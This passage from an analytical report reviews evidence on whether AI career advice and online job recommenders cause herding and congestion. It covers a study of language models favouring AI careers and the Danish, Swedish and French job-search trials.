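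This is reassuring about cascades in job search, but much less so about chat assistants. Job seekers spread out when they can see a crowd, but someone who asks an assistant for a suggestion usually can't see how many others received the same one. The survey also suggests that people will pay less attention to the crowd, even when they can see it, if the assistant estimates their chances. That estimate would need to account for everyone else who got the same advice.

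In the Facebook data, some vacancies attracted more than 100 applications while others in the same area and week got fewer than five. The number of times a vacancy appeared on people's screens had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of applications it received. The site's ranking, a shared signal that users didn't see, may have directed people to the same vacancies, though a ranking that learns from users will also promote whatever is already popular.

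Another gap between these experiments and career advice is that both concern vacancies, where competition is obvious, and neither tested how people choose an occupation. Someone choosing an occupation may see its popularity as a good sign, because a field like nursing has room for far more people than one hospital post does.

### What assistants recommend when asked for the best careers

A shared adviser can cause herding in occupations only if its suggestions lean the same way for many people. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, by Benaya Trabelsi, Jonathan Shaki and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 100 prompts covered investment, study, careers and start-ups, with five questions in each area and five wordings of each question. A typical careers prompt was "What are the top 5 career paths right now?"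 The models had to return five ranked suggestions and no explanation.

The researchers counted a list as including AI if it used an explicit term such as "machine learning" or "prompt engineering". These are the results for the two areas that bear on careers:

| | Lists that included an AI option | Average position of the highest AI option |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | 61.45% (169 of 275) | 1.7 |
| Study | 98.55% (271 of 275) | 1.1 |

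Across all four areas, AI appeared in 75% of lists and usually came first when it did, with an average position of 1.2. It came first less often in the careers lists. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% for IBM's Granite to 86% for Google's Gemma. The careers figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 76%, because it is based on only five distinct questions.

A high ranking for AI isn't evidence of bias, since AI may be one of the best fields to enter. Trabelsi and colleagues accept this and call the result prominence, because no authoritative ranking exists to check it against. They therefore ran a second test on how much jobs pay, which can be checked against records.

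Researchers used US government records of jobs that employers wanted to fill with foreign professionals on H-1B visas. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked 11 models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and every model overestimated pay by more for the AI jobs.

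To isolate the effect of the title, the researchers took 495 matched pairs and swapped the job titles, keeping everything else in the prompt the same, including location, occupation and industry. The AI-related title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%, but the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.66% more in the records. For a job that a model would estimate at $100,000 under its ordinary title, the AI title would typically raise the estimate to about $110,200, compared with about $102,700 based on the difference in the records.

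The title swap is good evidence that the word changes the answer, but weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The benchmark was the "prevailing wage", the going rate that an employer reports for that kind of work in that area, not what the employer paid. If employers pay AI specialists above the going rate, some of the apparent overestimate is accurate. Skilled jobs for visa holders are also a narrow part of the labour market. The swap changed the whole title, so other words in it may have contributed.

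In a third test, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials US college programmes had awarded. Relative to the recorded numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. A student who asked how popular an AI programme was could therefore get an exaggerated answer, and apparent popularity is the kind of signal that starts a cascade.

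The recommendation test has serious limits as a guide to real advice. Each prompt was a single short question that gave no details about the user and asked for the "best", "top" or "most promising" options at the moment. Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. The models couldn't search the web, and the researchers turned off or minimised extended reasoning where they could. Most importantly, no human read the lists, so the study didn't measure what anyone did as a result.

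### Does personal detail spread people out?

Personalised answers may still spread people over enough different jobs to prevent herding. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini two versions of the same CV that differed only in cues to the applicant's identity. On average, the two top-five lists had between two and three job titles in common. If advice varies that much for one person, it seems unlikely that a million people would all get the same advice.

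This objection probably rules out the extreme case in which everybody gets an identical recommendation, but not a milder form of herding. Different titles can belong to one occupation, so a comparison of lists would count "HR manager" and "people operations lead" as variety even though two people following those recommendations would compete for the same jobs. Two lists of five can also have the same top recommendation when the other four differ.

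Personalisation also depends on how much users can tell an assistant about themselves. A welder with 20 years' experience can give plenty of detail, while a 16-year-old who has done two weeks of work experience in a shop can offer little beyond favourite subjects. The least experienced people probably ask the questions closest to those in the Bar-Ilan test, and they have the most freedom to choose a different occupation. Nobody has tested this directly, but a researcher could send assistants a few thousand realistic requests from school leavers and count how many occupations appear in the answers and how often each comes first.

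The risk of herding depends on how far the advice departs from what people would have chosen anyway. Suppose 3% of 100,000 undecided students would pick an AI course without any advice. An assistant could recommend AI to half of the 100,000, with a different second choice for each student, and its answers would look varied. The number of extra AI students would depend on how many people acted on the recommendation to study AI.

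### How many people follow the advice

The evidence on this depends heavily on whether researchers ask people what they did or watch them do it.

The highest figure comes from a randomised trial, mentioned earlier, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of those who talked to GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure combines health, careers and relationships, and it covers advice of any size. It would count someone who updated a CV at GPT-4o's suggestion but didn't change occupation.

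Surveys give lower figures. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 18% of people in the UK, and 40% of Generation Z, had made a personal decision based solely on a chatbot's advice. Uswitch is a price comparison site, and the poll wasn't about careers. In the Oklahoma survey that Coacci wrote up, nearly a fifth of Americans said that AI had introduced them to a career path they had never considered, and technology and healthcare were among the fields they most often explored with it. This is the closest any survey comes to showing convergence, but considering a field is far from entering it, and both fields are popular even without AI.

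In the same survey, a fifth of young people said they would pursue their dream job even if AI warned them that it offered a poor return on investment. Nearly a quarter said they would reconsider, and 41% didn't know. "Don't know" may well be the honest answer, since people are poor at predicting how they will respond to advice they haven't received.

An experiment that observed people's choices found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

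Choosing a career differs from giving to charity. People already know how generous they want to be, and an adviser can't tell them much about it. An undecided student may know almost nothing about what a heat-pump engineer earns, so an answer could have more influence. But parents, entry requirements and months in which to change one's mind can all weaken the effect of career advice, and a short online experiment includes none of them.

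These results could all be true if people mostly follow advice they already agreed with, because they would then truthfully report following advice that changed little. If so, assistants would strengthen existing fashions more than create new ones. None of these studies can confirm this for careers, because none recorded both the occupation people favored before asking and the one they entered.

Even a small response could matter, because a single occupation or course attracts only a small share of people. In the example of 100,000 students, 3,000 would have chosen AI anyway. If just 2% of the other 97,000 followed the shared advice, 1,940 more would choose it, an increase of 65%. If 0.5% followed it, the increase would be 16%. A survey of a few thousand people could easily miss a shift of that size, but a university department with a fixed number of places would notice it straight away.

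## Congestion: the Danish trial of online job advice

Congestion is the fall in each person's chance of success as more people pursue the same limited openings. It can happen without herding, because it depends on how many people make the same choice, however they came to make it. Suppose 500 unemployed people each look up the vacancy figures and correctly conclude that the local care homes are short of staff. They aren't herding, because each relied on their own research, but if the care homes have 100 jobs between them, at least 400 of the 500 won't get one.

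Advice to try a less crowded occupation can therefore be correct, like the tip about the porter's job, and still get slightly worse with each person who follows it.

### Moving people between two occupations

Suppose occupation A has 100 vacancies and 200 job seekers, and occupation B has 200 vacancies and 1,000 job seekers. Everyone is qualified for both but applies in only one, and employers fill every vacancy. A job seeker has a 50% chance of work in A and a 20% chance in B, so the best advice for a single job seeker in B is to switch to A.

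| People who move from B to A | Chance in A | Chance in B | Total hires, every vacancy filled | Total hires, with frictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 300 | 206 |
| 50 | 40% | 21% | 300 | 208 |
| 200 | 25% | 25% | 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 14% | 40% | 300 | 203 |

If 50 people switch, they double their chances. If 200 switch, the odds are equal and nobody else has a reason to move. If 500 switch, their chance is 14%, compared with the 20% they started with and the 40% they would have had by staying while the others left.

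As long as employers fill every vacancy, total hires stay at 300, so any job one person gains is a job someone else loses. When 200 people move from B to A, they get 10 more jobs in total than they would have had in B. The 800 who stay in B get 40 more, because they have fewer rivals. The 200 people who were already looking in A get 50 fewer.

Real employers don't fill every vacancy. Some job seekers never see the advert, and some applications go to the wrong place or arrive too late. Economists call these obstacles frictions. They often assume that hires rise with both the number of job seekers and the number of vacancies, but that doubling only one of them less than doubles hires. The last column of the table assumes that hires in each occupation equal 0.35 × √(job seekers × vacancies), where 0.35 is an invented figure for how well people and jobs find each other. (The two columns of chances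 still assume that employers fill everything.)

With frictions, moving 200 people adds four hires, because some of A's vacancies would otherwise have stayed empty. Moving 500 people leaves three fewer hires than if nobody had moved. So advice can raise employment if it sends a moderate number of people to places short of applicants, although in this example it changes who gets jobs far more than how many people get them. Employers might also open more positions once applicants are easier to find, which would eventually reduce the crowding.

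### What Danish job seekers saw

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) tested this on job seekers using the website of Denmark's public employment service, with funding from the Danish employment ministry. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* followed all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. On average, they were 40 years old and had been out of work for about six months.

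The website suited an experiment well. Benefit recipients must log in at least once a week, so the advice would not reach only keen job seekers. They must also store a search profile listing the occupations they want, chosen from about 1,020. The researchers could link each person to government records of hours and pay for the following year, which ended at about the time of Denmark's first Covid lockdown.

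Each person's page showed two information cards, and chance decided which two:

- The control group saw a video about the website and a link to their own search profile.
- The suggestion group saw the video and a card naming up to three other occupations. Someone looking for work as a canteen manager might see "chef de cuisine", "kitchen staff" and "chef".
- The vacancy group saw the video and a card with the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations they had stored, such as 37.
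- The combined group saw both the suggestions and the vacancy count.

The site based its suggestions on the jobs other unemployed people had found. The researchers took records of every move from unemployment into a job in Denmark between 2013 and 2016, leaving out people who had been on benefits for less than four weeks. For each occupation, they listed the five other occupations people had most often moved into. They used data on current vacancies and educational requirements to keep the site from suggesting occupations that had no openings or that the person couldn't enter. At each login, the site picked one of the person's stored occupations at random and showed up to three suggestions from that occupation's list, skipping any already in the profile.

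This approach follows *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), in which Belot, Kircher and Muller invited job seekers to a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. The half who saw related occupations drawn from labour-market data considered a broader set of jobs and got more interviews.

A list of moves that many people have made is good evidence that those moves are possible. However, as Altmann and colleagues describe it, the method accounted for vacancies but not for how many other people would see the same suggestion. Every canteen manager in the country received suggestions from the same five occupations.

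### Varying how many people get the advice

To measure spillovers, the researchers used two rounds of random selection.

The researchers first divided Denmark's 98 municipalities at random into three sets, matched on traits such as unemployment, labor market tightness, education and age. In 10 municipalities nobody got advice, in 44 about 60% of job seekers did, and in the other 44 about 90% did. Within each of those 88 municipalities, the researchers then randomly chose who got advice and which of the three kinds they got.

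This allows two comparisons that a one-town trial doesn't. If untreated people do worse in places where most others get advice, the advice harms people who don't get it. If treated people do worse in those places, the advice loses value as it spreads.

Because people commute, someone in an untreated municipality may compete for jobs with treated people next door. Altmann and colleagues therefore measured treatment intensity as the share of treated people among all job seekers in a person's own and bordering municipalities. This share ranged from 10% to 91% and averaged 66%. They sorted people into three bands: 50% or less (10,746 people), between 50% and 75% (59,032), and above 75% (22,320). The largest effects appeared in the lowest band, which contains only about 12% of the sample.

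### Gains that vanish as the advice spreads

Benefit recipients must record roughly two job applications a week on the website, which let the researchers see where people applied. In the first four weeks, the suggestion group sent 27.1% of its applications to occupations that the system would suggest, compared with 26.5% for the control group, and a slightly smaller share to the occupations in their profiles. The vacancy group sent a larger share than the control group to the occupations in their profiles and a smaller share to those the system would suggest. All three treated groups applied in occupations with 7% to 8% more vacancies per job seeker than those the control group chose.

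A simple comparison of treated and untreated people across the country shows little benefit. None of the three kinds of advice raised the chance of finding a job within a year. The suggestion group earned 2.4% more in the first six months, but the difference had faded by the end of the year. The vacancy group earned 1.9% more over the year. The combined group did no better than the control group.

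The results differ greatly by treatment intensity. The table shows the differences in hours worked and Danish kroner earned over 12 months between each treated group and untreated people in the same band. The average person worked 779 hours and earned about 146,000 kroner (roughly €19,600).

| Share of local job seekers treated | Suggestions | Vacancy count | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | +76 hours, +12,700 kr | +73 hours, +12,400 kr | +52 hours, +11,400 kr |
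| 50% to 75% | +3 hours, +1,200 kr | +20 hours, +3,000 kr | +4 hours, +100 kr |
| Over 75% | −13 hours, −2,000 kr | −6 hours, −700 kr | −10 hours, −900 kr |

In the low band, suggestions and vacancy counts each raised hours and earnings by about 8.5% to 9.5%. In the middle band, only the vacancy group did measurably better than the control group. In the high band, no group did, and the small negative estimates are too close to zero to be evidence of harm. The plain comparison showed little effect because it averaged a few places where the advice worked with many where it didn't.

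The trial did not harm untreated job seekers, unlike some earlier trials of job-search help in France and Sweden. If anything, untreated people earned slightly more where more of those around them got advice. Their earnings rose by about 0.5% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of job seekers treated, though a result that large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. In conference slides with the same title, *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) reported only that the average untreated job seeker was unaffected. The benefit to untreated people is therefore the least secure of the results.

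An average can also hide losses. In the example of the two occupations, the move helps 800 untreated people in B and hurts 200 people in A. Untreated Danes who were already applying for the suggested jobs could likewise have lost out while others gained from having fewer rivals. The control group also included only people on unemployment benefits in March 2019, so a school leaver or a waiter looking for a better job could have lost a place to a treated job seeker without appearing in the trial.

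### Separating the advice from the crowding

To separate what the advice did from what other people's advice did, the researchers used a regression, a formula whose coefficients a computer chooses to fit the data as closely as possible. Apart from the adjustments for age, education, work history and so on, the formula is

*Y* = *αD* + *γT* + *δ*(*D* × *T*)

Here *Y* is how much more a person earns than a similar untreated person in a place where nobody gets advice. *D* is 1 for someone who got the advice and 0 for someone who didn't, and *T* is the treatment intensity, from 0 to 1. The three coefficients have these meanings:

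- *α* is the direct effect, the gain to someone who gets the advice when nobody else nearby does.
- *γ* is the spillover on untreated people as the advice spreads from nobody to everybody.
- *γ* + *δ* is the spillover on treated people.

For the suggestions, the estimates for yearly earnings are *α* = 18,412 kroner, *γ* = 7,915 and *δ* = −26,198. The spillover on treated people is therefore 7,915 − 26,198 = −18,283 kroner, which almost cancels the direct effect, *α*. Under the formula, if everybody got the suggestions, each person would earn 18,412 − 18,283 = 129 kroner a year more than if nobody did, which is less than 0.1% of average earnings.

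Putting other values of *T* into the formula shows who would gain at each stage:

| Share of job seekers treated | Gain to a treated person | Gain to an untreated person | Average gain over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,600 kr | 800 kr | 2,400 kr |
| 50% | 9,300 kr | 4,000 kr | 6,600 kr |
| 90% | 2,000 kr | 7,100 kr | 2,500 kr |

By this formula, advising about half of job seekers does the most good. This result comes partly from the mathematics, because if spillovers grow in a straight line and cancel the whole gain at 100%, the average gain has to be largest near the halfway point. The table also treats all advice as suggestions, while *T* counts people who got any of the three kinds, and the gains to untreated people depend on *γ*, which is uncertain. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the straight line with the three bands.

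The result in the middle row cannot happen in a labour market with a fixed number of jobs and hours, because gains and losses would add up to zero. Either the advice helped to fill vacancies that would have stayed open, or people outside the trial lost what the people in it gained. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. In both cases, a full roll-out, which a government would naturally choose after a successful pilot, removes nearly all of the benefit. In their slides, Altmann and colleagues conclude that it seems impossible to improve everyone's prospects in this way and that governments have to decide whom to advise.

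### Were the treated job seekers in each other's way?

Altmann and colleagues attribute the fading gains to competition among treated people. People with similar profiles got similar advice, so they would have tended to converge on the same occupations. To check this, the researchers calculated the number of applications per vacancy in the occupations each person applied to, which they could do for about three-quarters of the sample.

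Where few people got advice, the suggestion group applied in occupations with roughly half as many applications per vacancy as the control group's. That advantage shrank as the share of people who got advice rose, and above about 64% the formula implies that the suggestion group applied in the more crowded occupations. Congestion would produce this pattern.

The details fit this explanation less well. As treatment intensity rises from 10% to 90%, measured competition falls by about half for untreated people and rises by only about 16% for treated people, yet treated people's earnings changed most. The advice redirected fewer than one application in a hundred, so it is also hard to see how it could have halved anyone's competition. The measure probably also reflects other differences between places. Over the full 12 months the pattern was weaker, perhaps because people who faced more competition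 changed their job search again.

Congestion is still the most likely reason the gains faded, because it explains why treated people did worse in places where many others were treated, while untreated people did not. But the application records support this explanation only weakly.

### Is so large a gain believable?

The application records also give reason to doubt the gains, because applications changed so little compared with hours worked. The share of applications going to suggested occupations rose by 0.63 percentage points, or 2.4% in relative terms. At two applications a week, that is about one redirected application for every 20 people in the first four weeks. In the low band, every 20 people worked about 1,500 extra hours in total over the year.

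A strong response from a few people, while the rest ignored the card, may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. If only one person in 20 responded, that person would have to account for all 1,500 hours, about 40 weeks of full-time work. Most people in the sample found some work within the year anyway, so few of them could have gained that much.

A better explanation is that following the suggestions was not the main way the advice helped. The vacancy group gained about as much as the suggestion group while applying to a narrower range of occupations. Each treated group applied where tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker, was higher. Under the square-root formula used above for frictions, the suggestion group's 8.4% increase in tightness raises a person's chance of being hired by about 4%, which would account for roughly half of the gain in earnings.

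The records also miss part of what people did, because job seekers only have to record a minimum number of applications to keep their benefits. Someone who saw 37 vacancies nearby and sent several extra applications may not have recorded them all. The analysis covered shares of applications, not their total number, and its main results stop after four weeks, although the cards stayed on the page for months. A later trial on the same website may fill some of these gaps. According to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *The more, the better?*, it ran from June 2024 to June 2025 and was designed to record each click on the site and what job seekers believed about their prospects.

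The remaining possibility is that the estimated gain is too large. It comes from the low band, which is small. Many of the untreated people in that band probably live in the ten municipalities where nobody got advice, so the estimate partly compares people in different towns rather than neighbours. The estimate also varies between accounts. The Tinbergen Institute's seminar abstract, *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), gives gains of up to 12%. The December 2022 working paper, the source of the figures above, gives 8.5% to 9.5%, and the researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor gives more than 5%. *The Review of Economic Studies* published the article in 2026, and its estimates may differ again. In all three earlier accounts, the gain disappears when most job seekers get the advice.

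Altmann and colleagues checked for differences between areas with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They took 98,452 people who had been on benefits in March 2018, a year before the trial, and matched each person to the treatment intensity their area would have in 2019. If the low-intensity areas had been better places to look for work, these people would have earned more there too. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between treatment intensity and job finding, hours or earnings.

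This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a real difference between towns as large as the effect of the advice. Its best estimate was that earnings fell by 6,709 kroner as the treatment intensity rose from 0 to 100%, with a margin of error of about 14,000 kroner either way. If that fall were real, it would explain more than a third of the crowding among treated people. It would also mean that the benefit to untreated people was larger than estimated, as Altmann and colleagues point out. It would matter less for the gap between treated and untreated people in the same area, since they share a labour market.

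Who benefited is better evidence that the gains are real. In the low band, suggestions helped mainly people whose stored occupations had few vacancies, raising their hours about four times as much as other people's. We would expect this if the advice works, because people searching in such occupations have the most to gain from hearing about another. Vacancy counts added 116 hours for people who had been unemployed for more than 109 days and 29 hours for the rest. Similarly, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, found large gains in earnings and stable employment when a job search site suggested occupations to long-term unemployed people, with the largest gains among those who had been out of work longest.

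The gain from advising a minority is therefore probably real, though perhaps nearer 5% than 9%. If the gain is smaller, the loss from crowding is too, because both estimates depend on the same few places in the low band. In the high band, where more than three-quarters of job seekers got advice, it gave them no measurable advantage. That result is more reliable because it covers twice as many people.

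### From a website to a chat assistant

The Danish thresholds of 50% and 75% can't be applied directly to chat assistants, which could cause crowding at a lower or higher share of use. The cards offered only a few job titles or a number, which people could easily ignore. If a chat assistant that discusses someone's career at length changes more minds, crowding would begin when a smaller share of people use it. But an assistant isn't limited to five alternatives for each occupation, so if its suggestions vary enough, a larger share of people could use it before crowding began.

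The share of users that matters is the one among people competing for the same jobs, which may be very different from the share in the whole population. Suppose 30% of all job seekers ask one assistant for advice, but 80% of those looking for a first job in software do. The national share would fall in the Danish trial's low band, but the share among software applicants would fall in its high band. If the assistant told many of these applicants to try data analysis, people already looking for analyst jobs would face more competition whether or not they used the assistant.

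## What other large trials found about crowding

In the Danish trial, advice stopped helping once most job seekers in an area received it. Trials elsewhere have tested job recommendations on many more people, and the largest, in Sweden, found little congestion. But the Swedish recommendations added only about half an applicant to each vacancy. Two large French trials changed people's behaviour even less, so none of the three put much pressure on the labour market.

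### Randomising the jobs as well as the people

Sweden's public employment service runs Platsbanken, a job board that lists almost every vacancy in the country. In *How can AI improve search and matching?* (2023), Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot describe a recommender they built for it, which learned only from clicks. If two people had clicked on many of the same vacancies, the system recommended to each the others that only one of them had clicked on. It retrained every day on the previous 30 days of clicks and listed up to ten vacancies for each person. The site showed the first four at the bottom of the page, with a button for more.

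The trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Half of the users, chosen at random, saw their lists of recommended vacancies, and only a random half of the vacancies could be recommended. The other vacancies stayed on the site as ordinary adverts, but the recommender never showed them, even to users whose lists included them. Economists call this two-sided randomisation.

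A trial that randomises both job seekers and the vacancies a site may recommend can detect displacement, which is when one person gets a job at another's expense. Suppose the system matches a woman in the control group with a porter's job at the hospital and a cleaner's job at the bus depot. The site may recommend the porter's job to other people but not the cleaner's. She sees no recommendations, so this difference doesn't affect which job she applies for. If people like her get the recommended jobs less often than the held-back ones, the likely reason is that other people followed the recommendations. A trial that randomises only job seekers doesn't allow this comparison.

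Le Barbanchon and colleagues studied 59 million pairs of a registered job seeker and a vacancy on that person's list. The table shows their estimates as an index of the chance that the person got the job, set to 100 for pairs where the person saw no recommendations and the site held back the vacancy.

| | Vacancy the site could recommend | Vacancy the site held back |
|---|---|---|
| Job seeker who saw recommendations | 106 | 97 |
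| Job seeker who saw none | 98.5 | 100 |

People who saw recommendations moved some of their applications from the held-back jobs to the recommended ones, so they got more of the recommended jobs and fewer of the held-back ones. The bottom row measures congestion. People who saw no recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get a job that the site was recommending to others.

Averaged across each row, people who saw recommendations did about 2% better than those who didn't. Le Barbanchon and colleagues split that gap into three parts and conclude that congestion hardly mattered. Extra applications added 3.1%, their lower success rate took away 1.0 percentage point, and congestion took away less than 0.1.

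That split leaves out most of the harm congestion could do. An extra applicant for the porter's job hurts everyone else who applies, whether or not they saw a recommendation, so comparing the two rows cancels out most of the loss. The average effect depends on what the index would have been without the system. If it would have been 100, people who saw recommendations gained about 1.4%, the others lost about 0.8%, and the average gain was 0.3%. If the held-back jobs became easier to get because some applicants had gone elsewhere, the average gain was larger, perhaps 1%.

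To settle this, the researchers kept some labour markets out of the trial from November 2021. They divided Sweden outside Stockholm into local markets by area and skill level, paired similar ones, and randomly chose one of each pair to have no recommended vacancies. Held-back vacancies in the participating markets received slightly fewer clicks and applications than vacancies in the untouched markets, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The employers did not differ measurably in size either.

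### Half an extra applicant per vacancy

Among about 245,000 registered job seekers, recommendations raised the share who found some work during the follow-up by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.7%, from 60.5% in the control group. A later version by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, puts the gain at 0.6%. It also estimates that recommending a particular vacancy raises the chance of working there by 5%, down from 10% in the earlier version, and again reports limited congestion.

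The recommendations caused little congestion because they added few applications to each vacancy. People who saw recommendations sent 31% more applications to the recommended vacancies, but those vacancies were only a small part of anyone's search, and total applications didn't measurably change. A vacancy that the site could recommend received about 2% more applications than one it excluded from recommendations. Vacancies typically received about 5.4 applications a week and stayed open for a month, so 2% is roughly half an extra applicant per vacancy.

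If an employer hires one person however many people apply, 2% more applicants should cut each applicant's chance by about 2%. The measured fall was 1.5%, so the Swedish result is compatible with almost complete crowding out, on a very small scale. It is also compatible with no crowding out, because each cell of the table includes only about 6,000 hires, and a 1.5% gap between two groups of that size often arises by chance.

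The researchers also designed the system to avoid congestion by removing every vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous month, roughly the most popular 15%. This was sensible for job seekers, but it meant the trial didn't test what happens when a recommender sends people to jobs that are already popular. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, conference slides discussing the research, Kostøl (2023) asked whether the filter was a missed opportunity to learn if AI could solve congestion.

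It's also unclear whether the system created any jobs. Firms with a larger share of recommendable vacancies didn't hire measurably more people, though Le Barbanchon and colleagues reasonably point out that a 2% rise in applications may be too small to show up in a firm's hiring. The extra people in work may have filled posts that would have stayed empty, or they may have taken jobs that other applicants would have got.

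### Emails that named firms likely to hire

La Bonne Boîte, a website run by the French public employment service, predicts which firms will hire in each occupation, even if they have not advertised a vacancy. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) used the site to test recommendations that took congestion into account. Their model of the local labour market assigned less value to each additional applicant it sent to the same firm, so it spread people across firms.

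In November and December 2019, researchers emailed links to particular firms to about two-thirds of the job seekers in 94 areas of France. The analysis covers about 40,000 firms, 533,557 people who were due to receive the emails and 266,740 who weren't. The researchers followed them for four months, until the first Covid lockdown.

A quarter of the treatment group clicked on a link. In a survey, people reported contacting 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, but the researchers estimate that they would have contacted 6.2% anyway. Each person received between four and five recommendations on average, so the emails produced about one extra application for every 20 people. The average job seeker sent about 40 applications over the same four months, according to a later set of slides, *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024).

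The emails had a correspondingly small effect on employment. About 19% of the control group found a job, and the emails made no clear difference to that rate. Short-term contracts rose by 1%, a result that would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The recommendations were good, as about one application in 143 to a recommended firm led to a job, while one in 386 would have done so if people had applied across all the firms on the site.

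To measure congestion, the researchers varied how often they recommended each firm. They recommended some firms to about 41 job seekers each and others to about 85. Applications to the second group succeeded 0.66% of the time, compared with 0.77% for the first, which is 13% lower. Congestion alone can't explain a gap that large, because the extra recommendations raised applications per firm by about 4%. Even if the number of hires had been fixed, that would have lowered success rates by only about 4%. Chance probably accounts for much of the rest.

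The trial's best-known claim about congestion was dropped in revision. A December 2022 version, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, estimated that the emails raised job finding overall, because sending some people to other occupations eased competition in crowded ones by more than it added elsewhere. By 2024, Behaghel and colleagues had judged their estimates of market-wide spillovers too imprecise to be informative. They had compared the 94 areas with areas outside the trial, and control job seekers who faced more treated rivals with those who faced fewer. Neither method could detect an effect from such a small change in applications.

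Another result from the project gives some reason to think that recommendations can fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty. *Directing job search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the research, found that firms advertised on the site hired 4% more people on permanent contracts. Some of those people may have come from jobs at other firms, so the increase doesn't measure new employment either.

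### Coaching without job listings

Bob Emploi, another French website, gave career advice and did not list jobs. Bayes Impact, the non-profit that built it, had access to the employment service's records, and its chief executive had said that the site could lower unemployment by up to 10%. Users entered their occupation, location and target salary, and the site scored their chances and ranked the steps they should take. It might tell someone in a crowded occupation to consider a related one with more demand, or someone with many applications but few interviews to rewrite their CV. It also sent encouraging messages.

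In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022) tested a website for job seekers on 212,277 recently unemployed people registered at 254 employment offices. In 2017, they invited a randomly chosen 56% to a session about the site and emailed them three times. About 27% of those invited attended or opened an account, and almost nobody in the control group did.

People who received the invitation used their personal contacts slightly more and were 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their caseworker. They felt better supported, but also slightly less motivated. They didn't search for longer, send more applications through the employment service's site, or apply to a wider range of occupations. Over 18 months, they were no more likely to find work than the control group.

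This null result is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of invited people who found any work. Most of those invited never used the site. If only users benefited, their gain could be at most about 1.5 percentage points, which is still far less than the chief executive hoped for.

Ben Dhia and colleagues randomised individuals who were competing in the same towns, so they couldn't measure spillovers directly. Displacement would have widened the gap between the treated and control groups, but no gap appeared. People also hadn't changed where they applied, so there was little change in behaviour that could have caused congestion. A 2026 version by Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, suggests that coaching may have to come with recommendations of specific jobs to improve employment.

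### Suggestions to employers and to the long-term unemployed

Recommendations can also go to employers. *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (Horton, 2017) describes an experiment in an online labour market where an algorithm suggested workers for employers to invite to apply. Employers with technical vacancies who got suggestions were 20% more likely to fill them. An earlier version, *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012), put the increase at nearly 17%.

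Horton found no evidence that the suggestions reduced hiring of other candidates. This encouraging result suggests that employers with suggestions didn't simply replace one worker with another. But it doesn't show whether employers without suggestions lost good candidates, or what would happen if the algorithm sent every employer to the same few freelancers, who can each accept only so many invitations.

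Belot and colleagues, whose work with the long-term unemployed found large gains in earnings and stable employment, added suggested occupations directly to people's searches on a job site, so job seekers didn't have to type them in. People who got the suggestions searched in more occupations and found more jobs in the suggested ones. Unlike the Bob Emploi trial, this one shows that automated advice can change the work people end up in. But gains to the people who got the advice don't establish whether anyone else lost a job.

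### Why the results differ

| | What the system suggested | Change in applications | Effect on work | Evidence on crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platsbanken, Sweden | Vacancies chosen for each person | 31% more to recommended vacancies, no clear change in total | Employment up 0.6% to 0.7% | Chance of getting a recommended job 1.5% lower for people who saw no recommendations |
| La Bonne Boîte, France | Firms likely to hire | About one extra for every 20 people | Short-term hiring up 1%, no clear change overall | Success rate 13% lower at firms recommended twice as often |
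| Bob Emploi, France | Steps to take, with no vacancies | No clear change | None in 18 months | No direct test |
| Horton's experiment | Workers for employers to invite | Not comparable | Technical vacancies 20% more likely to be filled | No sign that other candidates lost out |

Some of these differences are explained by how much people changed their job searches in response to the advice. Bob Emploi didn't change where people applied and had no effect on employment. La Bonne Boîte changed where people applied slightly and had a slight effect on employment, while Belot and colleagues changed people's searches directly and found a large effect. Denmark doesn't fit this pattern, because the suggestions there redirected only about as many recorded applications as the French emails added, yet the estimated gains in areas where few people got advice were many times larger than in France. That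 is another reason to prefer the lower end of the Danish range.

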